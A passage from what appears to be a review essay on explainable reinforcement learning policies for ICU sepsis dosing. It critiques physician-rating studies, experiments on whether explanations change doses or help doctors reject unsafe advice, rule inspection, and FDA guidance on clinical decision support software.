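*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* shows that a policy can become less stable on new data. When Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine audit on the newer MIMIC-IV records, the change in dose rose from 0.060 to 0.10 for MedDT, the imitation network, but fell to 0.01 for HCT-RL. Both sets of records come from the same hospital, so a different hospital could be a harder test. Ren and Liao also cite recent evidence that policies trained in intensive care have similar problems in new clinical settings. In an emergency department,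 for example, many patients have few laboratory results and no earlier doses.

Pei and colleagues reused their language model unchanged at a second site but refitted the numerical parts on local data. A hospital might similarly keep the guideline rules in a system like Delphi and retrain the network. Tao and colleagues tested Delphi only on MIMIC-III, so it isn't known whether its rules would remain useful elsewhere. Comparing the system with and without its guideline rules at a second hospital would test this, provided the policy stayed close enough to local practice to be evaluated from the hospital's records.

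## Do the explanations help clinicians decide?

An advisory policy can help a patient only if it improves her doctor's decisions. A good explanation should make doctors more likely to accept the right dose and reject the wrong one. Most studies have measured something easier, such as whether doctors like an explanation or find it clear.

### What early expert systems could not explain

MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford expert system that advised on antibiotics, was built from hundreds of IF-THEN rules and could answer a doctor's "why?" by printing the rule it was using. But a rule may not include the reason behind it, as William Clancey pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One of his examples is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but the rule didn't include this.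 A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

William Swartout tried to solve this problem in *XPLAIN* (1983). An existing program set doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and lowered the dose if a patient's blood calcium was high. The program could describe this step but not justify it. Swartout stored the medical facts separately, including that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms digitalis can cause. He also stored general principles, such as lowering the dose when a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangers. His software wrote the dosing program from these facts and principles and recorded how it did so, which allowed it to justify each step.

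The sepsis rules have the weakness Clancey described. The patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 gets a medium vasopressor dose because her pressure is low and her lactate is high, but the rule contains no reason for preferring a medium dose to a high one. Software could at least link a guideline rule to the panel's evidence. An extracted rule is based only on the network's Q-values, so Swartout's solution wouldn't work unless a clinician supplied the missing medical reason.

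### Delphi's physician study

Tao and colleagues asked eight intensive care physicians of varying seniority to rate, on seven-point scales, the treatments chosen for 50 real sepsis patients by Delphi and by the doctors who had treated them. The study was blinded, so the physicians were not supposed to know whose decisions they were rating. In a second blinded comparison with 30 items, physicians rated Delphi with its explanations against a reinforcement learning policy without any.

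| Measure | Delphi (50 patients) | Recorded doctors | Delphi (30 items) | Unexplained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction | 5.03 | 4.60 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.90 | 4.50 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Would adopt the treatment | 83.75% | 78.00% | – | – |
| Review time (seconds) | 12.1 | 4.18 | – | – |

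(The recorded doctors' scores for satisfaction and effectiveness follow from the percentage improvements in the paper's abstract.)

Delphi did slightly better than the recorded doctors on every rating. If each physician gave one verdict per patient, they would have adopted 335 of Delphi's 400 treatments and 312 of the doctors'. That difference is only about two standard errors even if all the verdicts are treated as independent, which verdicts by the same physician or about the same patient are not. The ratings also depend heavily on the cases. Delphi's safety score was one point lower in the second comparison than in the first, a drop about twice as large as its lead over the recorded doctors.

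The blinding may well have failed. Delphi's recommendations came with explanations written by a language model, while the recorded treatments probably came with no comparable reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for such reasons in the same database, MIMIC-III, by reading the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the paper's policy. They found general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no rationale for specific actions. Unless Tao and colleagues also wrote explanations for the doctors' decisions, a physician could have guessed that the treatments with explanations were Delphi's.

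The review times fit this suspicion. The extra eight seconds is about how long it takes to read 30 words, so the physicians may simply have had more text to read. Tao and colleagues instead take the extra time as a sign that Delphi made physicians reflect.

The 30-item comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, because the two policies can also recommend different doses, and physicians may have preferred Delphi's. The unexplained policy scored 4.5 for understandability, only 0.3 less than Delphi, so the physicians may have been rating how much sense the dose made to them. A better test would show Delphi's recommendations to some physicians with the explanation and to others without it.

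Physicians who rejected Delphi's advice gave these main reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| It omitted key factors | 30% |
| It was too simple and conflicted with clinical judgment | 25% |
| The explanation was not clear enough | 20% |
| Personal experience favoured another treatment | 15% |
| Safety concerns | 10% |

The most common reason for rejecting advice is partly encouraging, because it suggests Delphi's explanations may have helped some physicians reject advice for a good reason. A doctor can notice that a recommendation doesn't account for, say, a patient's heart failure only if she can see what it is based on. But nobody knows whether the rejected treatments were worse than the ones the physicians preferred.

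The same problem affects the whole study, because ratings for trust and safety are opinions about a treatment, and a persuasive but unfaithful rationale could raise them as much as a faithful one. The physicians judged safety partly by whether a treatment broke guidelines, so an explanation that cites a guideline could improve the safety score even if the dose stayed the same. POETREE's survey is similarly limited because it measured how well five clinicians thought they understood a model, not what they would do with it.

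### Do explanations change the dose?

Two experiments with the AI Clinician measured what doctors prescribed as well as what they thought. In the larger one, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set fluid and vasopressor doses for patients described on a screen. Each doctor did four practice cases and then 12 more from a set of 24. Depending on the case, the doctor saw:

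1. only the patient's data
2. the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
3. the AI's recommended doses
4. the AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different experimental conditions, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much the average dose differed from what doctors chose with only the patient's data.

| Extra information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
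|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The figures leave out the direction of the change, so chance differences between groups of doctors account for part of each one. Still, the AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow explained advice than those who didn't, which is another reason to be careful with Delphi's ratings.

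This was a weak explanation to test, though. It listed the five measurements on which a patient was closest to the average of her group in the AI Clinician. A doctor might learn that a patient's sodium and heart rate were typical of the group, which is no reason to give that group a particular dose. Some doctors said these measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible.

Sivaraman, Perer and colleagues, in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients from MIMIC-IV. They chose moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done. For the first patient, the clinicians had no AI advice. For the second they had a recommendation in words, for the third a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's grouping, and for the fourth a chart comparing five possible treatments by the AI's score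 and how often doctors had chosen each one.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone, and they reported a bigger boost to their confidence. But their decisions hardly changed. They matched the AI's direction for both drugs about 42 percent of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33 percent when they hadn't seen its advice. With 24 decisions per condition, the difference is about two decisions. The conditions always came in the same order, so some of the improvement in the ratings could be due to practice.

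The recordings show that a simple count of agreement misses part of the effect. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of the recommendation. The other 12 followed some parts and not others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, they gave the recommended fluid but waited a few hours before starting the vasopressor.

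A single reason for the whole recommendation doesn't help much when a clinician wants to accept only part of it. If a rule's conclusion is "give 180–530 mL of fluid and a medium vasopressor dose", the doctor can't tell whether her patient's high lactate was the reason for the fluid, the vasopressor or both. Separate rules for the two drugs would make it easier to accept one and reject the other. Clinicians could also use the treatment chart to see whether their own preferred dose scored nearly as well as the AI's.

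Explanations can also make a decision harder. Clinicians rated cases about one point more difficult with the treatment chart than without AI advice. One clinician expected the AI to rely on central venous pressure, found blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and spent extra effort guessing why. Another could not see why a low urea value was a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Clancey's criticism applies here too, because the chart listed the influential measurements without showing how they were medically connected to the treatment.

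Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which indicates whether more fluid would help. No explanation of a policy can supply this information, but a rule could at least make it obvious that the policy doesn't have it.

### Rejecting wrong advice

In both experiments, it was unclear which doses were right. A stricter test is to give doctors plainly dangerous advice and see whether they refuse it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had invented all the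 recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to drastically increase vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 63 of the 76 unsafe doses (83 percent) and 44 of the 152 safe ones (29 percent). For 92 percent of the unsafe doses, they either said they would stop the dose or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Comparing 83 percent with 29 percent is fairer than the abstract's comparison of 92 percent with 29 percent, because only the 92 percent includes requests for a senior opinion.

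These are good results for human oversight, but the unsafe doses were extreme, so subtler mistakes would probably get through more often. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be after months of good advice. Two junior physicians also gave in when the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation.

Unsafe advice could still influence physicians' own prescriptions. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

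$$\frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

A physician who starts at a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and ends at 0.15 has moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation, which gives an influence score of 0.25. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe doses are further from what a physician would normally give, so moving the same fraction of the way produces a bigger change. Physicians changed the vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected many of these doses.

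Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training cases. No physician saw a recommendation without these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped anyone reject one.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 physicians. On average, they fixed their eyes on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75 respectively, which was not a clear difference. If physicians had used the explanations to work out what was wrong, one might expect them to look longer when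 the advice was unsafe. But 19 people were too few to rule out a real increase, and a physician may need only a glance to see that a reason is absurd. The physicians' reports of how useful they found an explanation were again unrelated to how much they looked at it.

Research on other medical decisions suggests that explanations may help clinicians use good advice without helping them spot bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) discuss an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite a study of chest X-rays in which explained advice made physicians who weren't specialists in the task more accurate.

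A proper test needs both kinds of advice, with and without explanations. The result to look at is how well doctors distinguish between them:

$$D = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{unsafe advice}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{safe advice})$$

In Festor and colleagues' experiment, $D$ is 83 − 29 = 54 percentage points. Suppose explanations made doctors more trusting, so that they stopped only 73 percent of unsafe and 19 percent of safe recommendations. Adherence would rise, but $D$ would still be 54 and more patients would get dangerous doses. Stopping safe recommendations also has drawbacks. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, doctors who behaved as in the experiment would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe recommendations out of every 1,000.

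None of these sepsis experiments tested logical rules, which could plausibly do better than a list of measurements in some situations. If somebody entered a lactate of 3.8 when the result was 1.3, the condition "lactate is high" might prompt a doctor to check. A rule such as "IF lactate is very high THEN reduce the vasopressor" would look wrong to most doctors at once, while a chart would show only that lactate was important. But when a policy recommends too high a dose for sensible reasons, such as low blood pressure and high lactate, the rule might make the doctor more likely to accept the dose.

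### Inspecting a few decisions in advance

A doctor at the bedside may have only seconds to judge a rule. Zhang and colleagues moved the review of rules to an earlier stage, when clinicians can take hours. They also reduced the amount to review by looking only at situations where doctors had treated similar patients differently.

They used 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-III and four possible actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The method has four steps:

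1. Learn which measurements matter most for predicting doctors' choices, and use them to calculate how similar any two patient states are.
2. For each state with a MAP below 65, find the very similar states. If at least 20 similar cases received one treatment and at least 20 received another, the state is a decision point.
3. Group the decision points into decision regions.
4. Use reinforcement learning to choose a treatment for each region, and leave everything else to usual practice.

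The similarity in step 1 is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\lVert w \odot x - w \odot x' \rVert^2\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the lists of measurements for two states, and $w$ gives each measurement a learned weight. Identical states score 1, and Zhang and colleagues required at least 0.95.

This approach reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 decision regions. A clinician can see all 19 recommendations on one chart, next to what doctors usually did and the average measurements in each region. Like Matsson and colleagues' policies, this policy keeps to treatments that doctors had often given. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

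The inspection produced specific criticisms. In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low and the other measurements were not worrying. Doctors tended to give vasopressors there, but two of the policy's three versions, each trained with different rewards, recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought this could be reasonable. In region 6, the policy recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of both and needed extra oxygen, even though more fluid could enter their lungs. In regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the lowest blood pressures, two versions recommended no treatment.

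Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment made little difference to these last patients because they were so ill. But the recommendation might also be the toxic mimicry that Ren and Liao describe, if doctors had moved some of these patients to comfort care. Clinicians can question "no treatment for the patients with the lowest pressure" before the policy advises on any patient, but they could miss the same recommendation in a network that makes a separate recommendation for each patient.

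The model also changed during development in response to comments from clinicians, who asked for extra measurements and for a focus on patients with a MAP below 65. The policies' estimated value rose in the last round of changes.

The four actions in this approach don't include doses, although dosing is the difficult part of many sepsis decisions. Averages for a region can also hide patients who need different treatment. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether independent clinicians would find the same faults, or whether correcting them would help patients. Still, this approach seems a better use of readable recommendations than asking a busy doctor to detect errors one patient at a time.

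### Is validation more important than explanation?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that medicine should stop relying on explanations to make AI safe. Current methods, they say, can give a rough idea of how a model works in general but can't reliably justify a decision about one patient. For example, a heat map on an X-ray can show which area influenced a model, but not which feature of that area mattered. The doctor has to guess, and may assume it was the feature she would have looked for herself. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather see thorough validation on varied groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding the mechanism, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

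The sepsis experiments partly support this argument. Explanations changed doctors' opinions of the advice more than they changed the doses doctors chose. Several clinicians told Sivaraman and colleagues that they would trust the system only after seeing good evidence that it improved outcomes. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5, but the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2.

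Good results on old records don't guarantee that a system will help patients. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on such records but made outcomes worse in real use. A doctor could have understood every alert without discovering the harm.

Supporters of explanation can reply that a trial measures an average effect. If a policy saved 20 more patients in every 1,000 overall but harmed people with heart failure, the trial might be too small to detect the harm. Someone reading the policy's rules could notice the danger beforehand if a rule recommended a large volume of fluid without mentioning the heart. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model. They mainly object to using them as reassurance about individual patients, and this objection applies less to policies made of readable rules, because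 the rules shown are the ones that produced the dose.

Treatment advice is also harder to validate than a drug. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians won't follow a system until a trial has validated it, but a trial can't measure the system's benefit if clinicians don't follow it. When clinicians follow only half a recommendation or delay it, the trial's result depends partly on those choices.

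They suggest extracting specific recommendations from a model, validating each one for a particular type of patient, and introducing them in stages. This is the most convincing reply to the sceptics, because it uses readable recommendations to make validation possible. A hospital could take Zhang and colleagues' recommendation for region 2 and run a trial of withholding vasopressors from patients with slightly low pressure and otherwise reassuring measurements, but nobody could run a separate trial for every state in which a network gives advice. If the recommendation worked, doctors could also follow it without a computer.

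I would put validation first when a hospital is deciding whether to use a policy on patients.

### What the US regulator asks

In the United States, the question of whether a doctor can check the reasons has legal consequences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29, explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

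1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It uses medical information about the patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment instead of directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the software's intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and the data it is based on. They should also describe in plain language how the method works and what validation studies found. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected data, and it helps if the doctor can see how the logic applied to that patient. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the legal condition in other ways.

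One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but doctors can't see exactly which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced a recommendation. The FDA counts this software as a device because doctors can't check the basis for its recommendations. A faithful rule would show which variables influenced a recommendation, but wouldn't provide the missing information about the data.

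Even perfect rules would probably not be enough for sepsis software to meet the fourth condition. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The list also includes software that estimates the risk of poisoning by digoxin, a digitalis drug, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk.

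A system that recommends a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock would almost certainly be a device too. It might also fail the first condition if it analysed continuous blood pressure readings, and the third if it gave one specific dose where several were reasonable. Being a device brings the system under FDA's oversight, however readable its rules are, but doesn't rule out its use. Rules for less urgent decisions, such as routine changes to a warfarin dose, are more likely to meet the fourth condition because the doctor has time to check them.
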